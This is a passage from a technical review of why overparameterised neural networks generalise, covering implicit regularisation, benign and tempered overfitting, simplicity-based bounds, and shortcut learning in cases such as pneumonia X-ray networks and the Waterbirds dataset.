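In linear models, gradient descent finds the smallest-norm fit without an explicit penalty on the norm. For squared loss, each gradient is a sum of the training inputs multiplied by their current errors, so weights that start at zero always remain a combination of the training inputs. Moving from these weights to any other exact fit leaves the training predictions unchanged, so the change is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to the weights themselves. By Pythagoras's theorem, it makes the weights longer. In the three-point example, the inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0), (2, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0, 1). Adding them in the amounts 0.54, −0.42 and 0.42 gives a shared weight of 0.54 − 0.84 + 1.26 = 0.96.

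The prediction depends on the starting weights. If the shared weight starts at 10 and the private weights at zero, gradient descent still fits all three points, but it ends with a shared weight of about 1.63 and predicts 6.5 at $x = 4$.

Classifiers usually train on a loss that keeps falling as the weights grow, so when a linear rule can separate the classes, the weights grow without limit. Lafon and Thomas explain that the direction of the weights still converges to the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

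This extends to deep networks only in part. Very wide networks with suitable random starting weights behave almost like linear functions of their weights, so gradient descent approximately finds the exact fit closest to the starting point. This result doesn't cover networks whose features change substantially during training. It's also unclear how much the training method matters. Wilson cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full dataset did nearly as well as the usual small random batches, and another in which researchers drew random weights until the loss was low and the resulting networks still generalised competitively. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Johannsen, 2026) reports that test error was 1.61 percentage points lower with small batches than with large ones. This is compatible with Wilson's position that the training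 method can help but isn't necessary for good generalisation.

Engineers can also penalize large weights explicitly with weight decay, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the training loss. In linear regression, this is ridge regression. Applied to all four weights of the three-point model, it gives a shared weight of $14.4/(15 + \lambda)$, so the explicit penalty adds to the implicit penalty of 1. The model no longer fits the points exactly, because the private weights shrink too. With $\lambda = 1$, the shared weight is 0.9, and each private weight stores only half of the error that the shared weight leaves at its point.

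Sterkenburg and colleagues use "regularisation" only for methods like this one, which accept a worse fit to get a simpler rule, and "inductive bias" for a preference among rules that all fit exactly. Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay, dropout and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Their networks did somewhat worse but still generalised well, so explicit regularisation can't be the main reason they generalise.

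### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

As the dataset grows, the noise a model has fit may become harmless or may keep raising its test error. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by the expected test error they approach as the number of noisy training examples goes to infinity. Harmless interpolation is usually called "benign overfitting" in this literature.

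| Type | Squared error approaches | Classification error approaches | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | the lowest possible | the lowest possible | Kernel regression with a fixed ridge penalty |
| Tempered | a higher, finite value | a value between the lowest possible and guessing | Copying the nearest training example's label |
| Catastrophic | infinity | guessing | Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel and no penalty |

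Copying the label of the nearest training example is a case of tempered overfitting. Suppose the true classes are clear-cut and a random 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are flipped. With enough data, the training example nearest a test point almost always belongs to the same class, but its label is wrong 10% of the time. The method therefore gets 10% of clean test labels wrong, and more data doesn't reduce that error.

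For linear regression, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the smallest-norm fit is benign. The answer depends on the spectrum of the data, which lists the variances $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the $k$ directions with the most variance, write $s_k$ for the total variance of the rest, and define two effective ranks:

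$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

If the rest consists of $p$ directions with equal variance, both ranks equal $p$. Let $k$ be the smallest number for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $n$. If $k$ is small enough compared with $n$, the noise adds an expected error of

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n} + \frac{n}{R_k}\right)$$

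up to a constant factor. The term $k/n$ is the ordinary cost of estimating $k$ weights from noisy data. The term $n/R_k$ is the cost of overlap, as with the random numbers above: it is small when there are many more weak directions than examples to store. Interpolation is benign if both terms and $r_0/n$ go to zero as $n$ grows. The condition on $r_0/n$ keeps the weak directions from soaking up the signal along with the noise.

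Suppose 10 directions have variance 1, a million have variance 0.00001, and there are 10,000 examples. Then $k/n$ is 0.001, $n/R_k$ is 0.01 and $r_0/n$ is 0.002, so the fit can absorb all the noise with little added test error. If the variances fall as $1/i^2$ instead, $r_k$ is only about $k$, so $k$ has to grow in proportion to $n$ and the added error does not vanish as $n$ grows.

Mallinar and colleagues calculated that if the variances fall as $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the test error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the lowest possible error. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, but simulations agreed with it closely. For the Laplace kernel, a similarity measure that falls off exponentially with distance, $\alpha$ is $1 + 1/d$ for data of dimension $d$. In ten dimensions, fitting the noise therefore raises the test error to 10% above the lowest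 possible. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall faster than any power of $i$, so its overfitting is catastrophic.

With infinitely many dimensions and a fixed spectrum, benign interpolation needs variances that fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum, such as $1/(i \ln^2 i)$. Bartlett and colleagues consider this unusual, and regard data with many more dimensions than examples and a little variance in every dimension as the more typical benign case. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the effective-rank conditions to other ways of measuring the size of the weights. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that fitting the noise can have very different effects on Gaussian and non-Gaussian data, even when the spectrum is the same.

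The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues doesn't cover deep networks, even very wide ones, because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components. The evidence on networks comes from experiments. Mallinar and colleagues flipped some of the labels in CIFAR-10 and trained image networks to tell animals from vehicles until they fitted every label. As the training set grew, the test error settled above the lowest possible level, at a value that rose with the share of flipped labels, so the interpolation was tempered. The same happened on a synthetic task where the correct answer was always 1. On photographs of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped early approached zero test error despite the flipped labels, but networks trained to an exact fit did not.

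Fitting noise usually does deep networks some harm, though much less than classical theory predicted. These experiments used moderate-sized datasets, and they don't settle whether deep networks can fit noisy training data exactly without harm on some tasks.

### Does simplicity explain it?

Wilson argues that none of this requires a new theory. He calls the preference for simpler rules within a flexible class a soft inductive bias, and ordinary models that have one behave the same way. A 15th-order polynomial with his penalty on higher powers matched or beat both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial on three problems, at every sample size. A Gaussian process, a much older method, can exactly fit CIFAR-10 training images with partly random labels and still classify test images reasonably well.

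He also relies on a theorem. Before seeing the data, give every rule $h$ a prior weight $P(h)$, with the weights summing to at most 1. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ every rule satisfies

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

The proof is the classical argument about flukes, except that the allowed probability of failure, $\delta$, is divided unequally among the rules. The bound for rule $h$ fails with probability at most $P(h)\delta$, and these probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. If a rule's prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, then a network that compresses to a small file and has a low training error must have a low true risk. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the argument to a random choice among many good networks, which takes fewer bits to describe than one specific network. Unlike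 bounds based on capacity, these bounds don't become looser just because a network could have fitted noise.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that this argument uses "simplicity" in a different sense from the classical theorems. Those theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of rules, while the new explanations appeal to the simplicity of one trained network, measured by its norm, smoothness or description length. They say they know of no theorem that connects any of these measures to generalisation the way capacity is connected to it, so the word "simplicity" makes an assumption about the data look like an established principle. They also object that PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only when the rules that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior.

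Part of this objection goes too far. Wilson's inequality is a theorem about individual rules, and it assumes only that the source produces independent examples. Anyone can check after training whether a particular network compresses well. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with 95% confidence, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of weights.

But the inequality depends on how much prior weight a rule was given in advance, not on how simple the rule is. If someone gives half the prior weight to a single very complicated rule, and that rule turns out to fit 50,000 images, the inequality adds only 0.6 percentage points to its training error. Short descriptions work because there are few of them, so the rules that have them form a small class, as in the classical argument.

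How simple a fit is also depends on how the data are described, as Sterkenburg and colleagues emphasise. In the three-point example, measuring $x$ in units ten times as large turns 1, 2 and 3 into 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The smallest-norm exact fit then predicts 0.51 at the position that used to be $x = 4$, instead of 3.84. The shared weight would have to be ten times larger to make the same contribution as before, so the smallest-norm fit relies mostly on the private weights.

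Description length depends on the programming language, but Wilson argues that switching languages adds at most the length of a compiler, typically kilobytes, which he considers negligible next to datasets of terabytes. That is reasonable for a large text collection but not for CIFAR-10. With 50,000 images, a network has to compress to about 1,400 bits for the inequality to add only 10 percentage points. An extra kilobyte raises those 10 points to 26.

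The two sides also often mean different things by "benign". Wilson mostly means that a network which could fit noise does well when trained on data with real structure, whereas Bartlett and colleagues mean that a network does well even after it has fitted noise. Wilson's inequality works well in the first case but badly in the second. If 15% of the CIFAR-10 training labels are random errors, a network that reproduces all the labels must on average take at least 54,000 bits to describe, whatever code is used. The inequality then adds at least 61 percentage points to its bound on the error, although the lowest possible error on labels from the same source is 15%.

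The bounds for language models don't explain why interpolating noise can be harmless, because these models are too small relative to their training text to interpolate it. Wilson reports informative bounds for models with billions of weights, and some of these bounds get tighter as the models grow. Simple counting shows why such bounds are possible. Storing 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 128 billion bits. If the 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example were independent, the inequality would add only about 5% of the loss's range, even without compression. Real tokens depend on one another and the usual loss has no upper limit, so the published bounds need extra steps, but they are real guarantees.

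Wilson is right that a preference for simple rules reproduces these effects in ordinary models, and that old theorems can certify a network after training. But as Sterkenburg and colleagues rightly point out, this doesn't explain why a simple rule should fit real data in the first place. Bartlett and colleagues answer that question for linear regression by showing that the smallest-norm fit predicts well only when the spectrum has the right shape. For deep networks, Wilson's answer is that real-world data also tend to have short descriptions. This is an empirical claim that may hold better for some kinds of data than for others. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, which found that the simplicity bias of standard networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables of data.

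## Why training favours features that are easy to extract

In the three-point example, changing the units changed which exact fit had the smallest norm. Scale matters in a similar way when two features predict the same label. A network may rely on the background of a photograph because the background predicts the label better than the animal does, or because the background fills more of the picture. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates these reasons into predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

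### Varying predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data in which they can vary how well a feature predicts the label independently of how easy the feature is to extract. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. Each number follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance 1, so its sign is the best guess at the label from that feature alone. The predictivity $\rho_i$ is the probability that this guess is right. A $\mu_i$ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a $\mu_i$ of 1.04 gives 0.85.

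The network never receives the two numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The amplification factors $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how much of the input each feature takes up. Doubling $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available but leaves its predictivity the same. A second way to change availability is nesting, which passes a feature through several random layers so that the network has to undo them.

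To measure which feature a trained network uses, they test it on 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$. With the network's answers $\hat{y}_i$ coded as +1 or −1, its reliance on the shortcut is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat{y}_i\,\text{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

Reliance is 1 for a network that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The best possible classifier also gives the shortcut some weight, so the shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that classifier's reliance.

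When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks were biased towards the more amplified one. Hermann and colleagues also report that a network can prefer a feature with a predictivity of 0.85 to one with 0.90 if the first has 64 times the amplification. This preference may only be relative to the optimal classifier, whose reliance is about −0.67 with these predictivities and the correlation they used. A network can therefore have a large positive bias, giving the shortcut much more weight than is optimal, while still relying more on the core feature.

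The bias grew with depth. Linear models were nearly free of it, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it. In images of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two features, ResNet-18 was biased towards the circle when the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, even when the circle was less predictive. In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour made networks rely more on the bird.

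### The first gradient step

A linear model with two features shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose each feature is +1 or −1, and the first matches the label 85% of the time and the second 90%. The average of label times feature is then 0.70 for the first and 0.80 for the second. Suppose also that the first feature is multiplied by 4, so the model computes $w_1 \cdot 4x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and that both weights start at zero.

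The first gradient step changes each weight in proportion to the average of the label times that weight's input, which is 4 × 0.70 for $w_1$ and 0.80 for $w_2$. To produce an output, the model multiplies $w_1$ by the amplified feature, which brings in another factor of 4. The first feature's contribution to the output therefore grows

$$\frac{16 \times 0.70}{0.80} = 14$$

times as fast as the second's. Amplification counts twice, once when the model learns the weight and once when it uses it. An amplification of 64 would give a lead of more than 3,500 to 1.

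This calculation covers only early training. Once the first feature accounts for most of the labels, the remaining errors are mostly on examples where that feature is wrong, and the second feature is usually right on those. The table shows how the two features' contributions change under squared loss with a step size of 0.005, assuming that their errors are independent.

| Step | Amplified feature (85%) | Other feature (90%) |
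| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 205 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| End of training | 0.37 | 0.59 |

When the features disagree, the model follows the one with the larger contribution, so it is right 85% of the time for about the first 200 steps and 90% of the time after that. The final contributions don't depend on the amplification, because a linear model can compensate for a larger input with a smaller weight. This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' linear models, which showed almost no bias. Because the model follows the less predictive feature at first, stopping training early can leave a network relying on that feature, even though it protects the network from mislabelled examples.

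### Why the lead can last

The linear model corrected itself only because the amplified feature was wrong on some examples. Suppose instead that both features are always right. Every example is then $(4y, y)$, every gradient points along (4, 1), and the two features' contributions to the output stay at 16 to 1 however long training lasts. A model that fits the labels exactly gets 94% of its output from the first feature and 6% from the second. Without the amplification, each would supply half.

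*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) studies how strengthening one feature reduces how much a network learns from another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) had introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a related case, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

The effect is especially strong with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. For two classes and an output $f$, this loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where the margin $m = yf$ is positive if the answer is right and large if the network is also confident. An example's gradient is proportional to

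$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If an easy feature has already given an example a margin of 5, that example does about 75 times less to teach the network any other feature than it did at the start.

Pezeshki and colleagues prove a version of this for the nearly linear case of very wide networks. They assume two classes, cross-entropy with weight decay, and two features whose learning is coupled. Increasing the strength of the stronger feature then lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one. In a small experiment, they trained a network with 500 hidden units on two curved bands of points. When a straight line could not separate the bands, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the bands slightly so that a straight line was enough, the network ignored the vertical coordinate almost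 completely. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

If confident outputs are the problem, penalising large outputs should help a network learn the weaker feature. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on Coloured MNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour usually matches the label in training but usually contradicts it in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. With the penalty it scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The penalised network had learned both the shapes and the colour rule. Given colour alone, it still followed the rule and scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network.

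The result supports the mechanism, but it isn't evidence that availability overrides predictivity. A quarter of the dataset's labels are deliberately wrong, so shape can predict at most 75% of them, whereas colour predicts about 85% of the training labels. Colour was therefore both more predictive and easier to extract. Hermann and colleagues make a similar criticism of the theory, whose notion of a feature's "strength" combines availability and predictivity. In this experiment, the researchers also tuned every method using the test data.

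### Large margins and memorised exceptions

When a linear model trains with cross-entropy, its weights approach the direction with the largest margin for their size. Training can therefore favour a shortcut over a core feature that is always right, provided the model can memorise the examples where the shortcut fails.

In a hypothetical set of 100 training examples, a faint core feature with value ±0.1 always matches the label, and a shortcut with value ±1 matches it in 95 examples. Each example also has a private feature of size 1, as in the three-point model. With the smallest weights that give every example a margin of 1, the core feature adds 0.17 to each margin. The shortcut adds 0.74 when it matches the label and subtracts 0.74 when it doesn't. The private features supply the rest, which is 0.09 for each ordinary example and 1.58 for each of the five exceptions.

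This model has no training error, but it misclassifies every new example on which the two features disagree. Using the core feature alone would require a weight of 10, with a square of 100. The squared weights of this solution add up to only 16.5, because memorising five exceptions adds less squared weight than amplifying a faint feature. With 1,000 examples and 50 exceptions, memorising adds more, and the contributions change to 0.66 for the core feature and 0.31 for the shortcut. The model then classifies new exceptions correctly.

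According to Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Puli and colleagues identified this preference for large margins as a main cause of shortcut learning. Lim and colleagues argue that it can't be the only cause. They prove for linear networks that a very strong penalty on the outputs turns the cross-entropy solution into the squared-loss solution, which can still depend on the shortcut. The example with 100 photographs' worth of private features is consistent with this, since its solution is also the smallest-norm exact fit under squared loss. Hermann and colleagues also found the bias in networks trained with squared loss.

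### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to extract because its relation to the label is complicated. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a classifier's decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. For a "linear" feature, one threshold separates the two classes. For a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so seven bands need six pieces.

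Shah and colleagues built datasets with one simple feature and many complex ones, each sufficient to predict every label. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across the test examples, which destroys its relation to the label. The network's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature, but didn't change when they shuffled all the complex features at once, even when there were 249 of them. The networks had enough capacity to learn the complex features, since they did so perfectly once the simple one was removed.

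They found the same thing with images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph. One class paired the digit 0 with automobiles, and the other paired the digit 1 with trucks. Four standard image networks used only the digits, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

The bias can raise error on new examples from the same source. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each seven-band feature predicted all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorised most of the exceptions, much as the linear model with private weights does. Shah and colleagues tried different learning rates, batch sizes, momentum values and weight decay values, and none fixed this, though they don't rule out that some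 other setting would.

They also prove that a network with one hidden layer learns a linear feature and almost ignores a three-band one. The proof covers a fixed number of steps from small random weights, so it's also about early training. These demonstrations used artificial data because real photographs don't come with a list of their features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out this weakness and rigorously define the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that the bias can do harm even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

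A preference for large margins doesn't necessarily prevent this, because training enlarges margins in the space of the network's internal features. Pezeshki and colleagues note that a large margin there can go with a small one in the input. In Shah and colleagues' data, a classifier that used every feature would have a much larger margin in the input than one that used only the simplest, meaning that someone would have to change the input much more to flip its answer.

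### Spectral bias and the tangent kernel

A function can also be called simple if its output changes slowly as its input changes. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reviews work by Rahaman and colleagues, who used Fourier analysis to split functions into slowly and rapidly varying parts. They found that networks learn the slow parts first, and named this spectral bias. It gives one reason to expect a network to learn a single threshold rather than seven alternating bands. The paper also describes experiments by Kalimeris and colleagues, in which a linear classifier could account for most of what a network had learned early in training.

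A common way to derive such orders of learning is the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs, the kernel measures how much a gradient step on one changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across inputs that training learns independently, each at a rate set by its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$. In very wide networks with squared loss, the share of pattern $i$ still unlearned after time $t$ is

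$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 16 is 99% learned in a sixteenth of the time that a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 needs.

Lim and colleagues identify shortcut features with the patterns that have the largest eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network trained with squared loss on data that form Gaussian clusters, where most of the examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. These larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their directions first. Their influence can also last. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, the final weight on the direction of a cluster holding a share $\pi_k$ of the data has size

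$$\frac{\pi_k}{v + \pi_k}$$

where $v$ is the average variance within clusters. With $v = 0.1$, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With $v = 0.001$, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, so the imbalance nearly disappears.

This appears to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who used the same kernel to prove that linear networks are unbiased and ReLU networks are not. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs on unchanged. In their approximation, which assumes very small variance, a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and $\mu$. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.90, the less predictive feature needs only 1.24 times the amplification of the other to match its product. The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size in practice.

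Lim and colleagues correctly object that variance in real data is not small, but the two results also measure different things. Lim and colleagues calculate how much weight the best linear predictor gives to the shortcut. In their experiments, Hermann and colleagues subtract an optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut and count only the remainder as bias. A linear network can therefore depend heavily on a shortcut because it is useful in the sample, without depending on it more than the statistics justify.

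Lim and colleagues also found that shortcut labels lined up more closely than the true labels with the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18. They chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions, which weakens this evidence. In a cleaner test, on digits with a patch in the corner, enlarging the patch from one pixel to 49 made the shortcut label line up better.

The kernel doesn't show whether gradient descent itself creates the preference for simple functions. According to Lai and Jin, Teney and colleagues found this preference in untrained networks with random weights and traced it to design choices such as ReLU. If so, gradient descent would start from functions that are already simple.

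### Do small batches help?

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* proposes a formal definition of a shortcut. It calls a feature core if two inputs share its value exactly when they share a label. To compare colour with digit class, take pairs of images that differ in colour but not in class, and pairs that differ in class but not in colour. For each kind of pair, compute how often the network gives both images the same answer, minus how often they have the same label:

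$$S_{\text{colour}} = \mathbb{E}[\text{same answer} - \text{same label} \mid \text{only colour differs}]$$

with $S_{\text{class}}$ defined likewise for pairs in which only the class differs. Colour is a shortcut relative to class if $S_{\text{colour}}$ is lower than $S_{\text{class}}$, and half the difference is the shortcut bias. A network that follows colour alone scores −1 and +1, for a bias of 1. One that follows the digits scores 0 on both.

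The definition of a shortcut is precise but too broad. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* proves that any classifier that is sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to the core feature, using the classifier's own answers as the shortcut. An error caused by fitting noise would therefore count as shortcut learning. The definition of a core feature is strict because the feature must match the label every time, and no feature of the image does if even a few labels are wrong.

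The same work models training as a game in which the examples are the players. Each example's gradient can train either a core subnetwork or a shortcut subnetwork, and the payoff is the resulting drop in that example's loss. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, and a few examples switch strategies at random. In this model, gradient descent on the full dataset ends with every example training the shortcut subnetwork, while small batches end with every example training the core subnetwork.

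With a batch size of one, once the network has learned the shortcut well, training the shortcut further barely reduces the loss, so training the core subnetwork reduces an example's loss more. With the full dataset, all examples share the same update. If most examples are training the shortcut, switching one to train the core subnetwork reduces its loss little, because the others still determine the update.

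The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. The two subnetworks must already exist and be separate, each example must have exactly one core and one shortcut feature, and the two theorems place different conditions on how far each subnetwork has been trained. In the direct comparison, on Coloured MNIST, accuracy on test data from the same source as the training set was 98.06% with batches of 128 and 97.10% with the full dataset as a single batch. Colour alone would give about 90%, so both networks had learned a good deal about shape.

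Small batches aren't enough to prevent the bias. Hermann and colleagues found it with batches of 64, and Shah and colleagues included batch size in their search. All three sets of experiments are compatible with the weaker claim that noisier updates sometimes reduce the bias.

### Where in the network the shortcut sits

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured which layers are responsible by training some layers on data with a shortcut and others on data without it. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 photograph. In the clean data the digit was random, and in the skewed data it almost always matched the photograph's class. They divided each network into six blocks, the last of which was a single linear layer, and tested on clean data. The shares of damage they report for ResNet-18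 correspond to these errors:

| Earlier blocks trained on | Last layer trained on | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean data | Clean data | 4.3% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 4.3% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 9.3% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 25.3% |

Training the last layer on skewed data did almost no harm when the earlier blocks had learned from clean data. Information about the digit didn't help those blocks during training, so the shortcut was barely available to the last layer. When the earlier blocks had learned from skewed data, training only the last layer on clean data removed about three quarters of the damage (67% to 88% across three datasets and four kinds of network).

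The swap suggests that the earlier blocks still extracted much of what the task needed, but the last layer gave it too little weight. This is milder than Tsoy and Konstantinov's description of the last layer as "forgetting" core features. It also differs from the extreme cases in Shah and colleagues' artificial data, where networks became insensitive to the complex features. One likely reason is that the networks in the swap had already trained on ImageNet, so they could recognise objects before they were trained on data containing the shortcut.

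No single block accounted for all the damage, and where networks encoded the shortcut depended on the shortcut. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's data on celebrity faces, where gender was a shortcut for hair colour, the fifth of the six blocks accounted for the largest share of the encoding in all four networks, between 59% and 65%. They summarise their results by saying that shallow layers mostly encode shortcuts and deeper ones mostly forget core features, but the first half of that summary doesn't fit the face data. A network can extract a corner watermark within a few layers, but it may need most of its depth to extract gender.

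## Shortcuts found in real data, and attempts to train them away

Researchers know what the shortcut is when they add it themselves, for example by blending a digit into the corner of a photograph, but in real data they have to find it first. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* investigates the best-known story about such a discovery and concludes that it probably never happened. In the story, a network seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs but had actually learned to recognise the weather or the time of day. Three cases from 2018 and 2019 are much better documented.

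### How researchers detect a shortcut

The most direct test for a shortcut is to break the correlation in the test data, for example by photographing cows on beaches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes shifted tests from contrastive tests. A shifted test measures average accuracy on a changed dataset. A contrastive test changes one thing in a single input, such as moving the same cow from grass to sand, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

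If the ordinary test set contains some exceptions, researchers can also split it into groups, one for each combination of label and suspected cue, and report accuracy on the worst group. Average accuracy can hide failures on the exceptions because they are rare.

A third method is to draw a heatmap of the image regions that contribute most to the network's answer. The heatmap does not show what the network extracts from those regions, or whether the answer would change without them.

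The first two methods require someone to suspect a particular cue, but some recent tools look for possible cues automatically. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of training texts without their labels and asks it for surface patterns that the task doesn't logically need. The model returns each pattern as a short piece of code that is true or false for any text. Researchers can then count how often the pattern occurs and edit texts to see whether it affects a classifier's answers. Domino, an earlier tool described in *SPELUNKA* (2026), finds the images a model does badly on and describes what they have in common.

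### Pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept X-rays from a third, in Indiana, for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

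A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from both systems combined, but 0.815 on those from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined AUC can be higher than both because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of all X-rays with pneumonia, but only 20% of those without it. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the images showed, gave an AUC of 0.861.

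To exploit this, a network has to recognise the hospital, which was easy. A separate network trained to do so correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. But Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have removed the cue. Later papers often omit this finding and say that the networks relied on the token instead of the lungs.

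A further experiment gives better evidence that the pneumonia network recognised hospitals, since showing that a network can do this doesn't prove that the pneumonia network did. The experiment used 10,000 patients from each hospital system and varied only how common pneumonia was in each.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
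| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the familiar hospitals, but it did not improve in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by roughly 0.1 either way. The table clearly shows a gap between familiar and new hospitals, but it's less clear that the networks trained with the shortcut did worse in Indiana than the balanced one.

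This wasn't overfitting in the strict sense. Zech and colleagues stopped training when performance on held-out images stopped improving, and all the scores are for patients the network had not seen. Training on X-rays from a single hospital wouldn't necessarily have solved the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could always tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

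Testing a network at a new hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can find many collapsed lungs by detecting the tubes. This may work at every hospital, but it's of little use for patients who haven't been treated yet.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset with a known shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of land or water, with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background.

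| Group | Training images |
| --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

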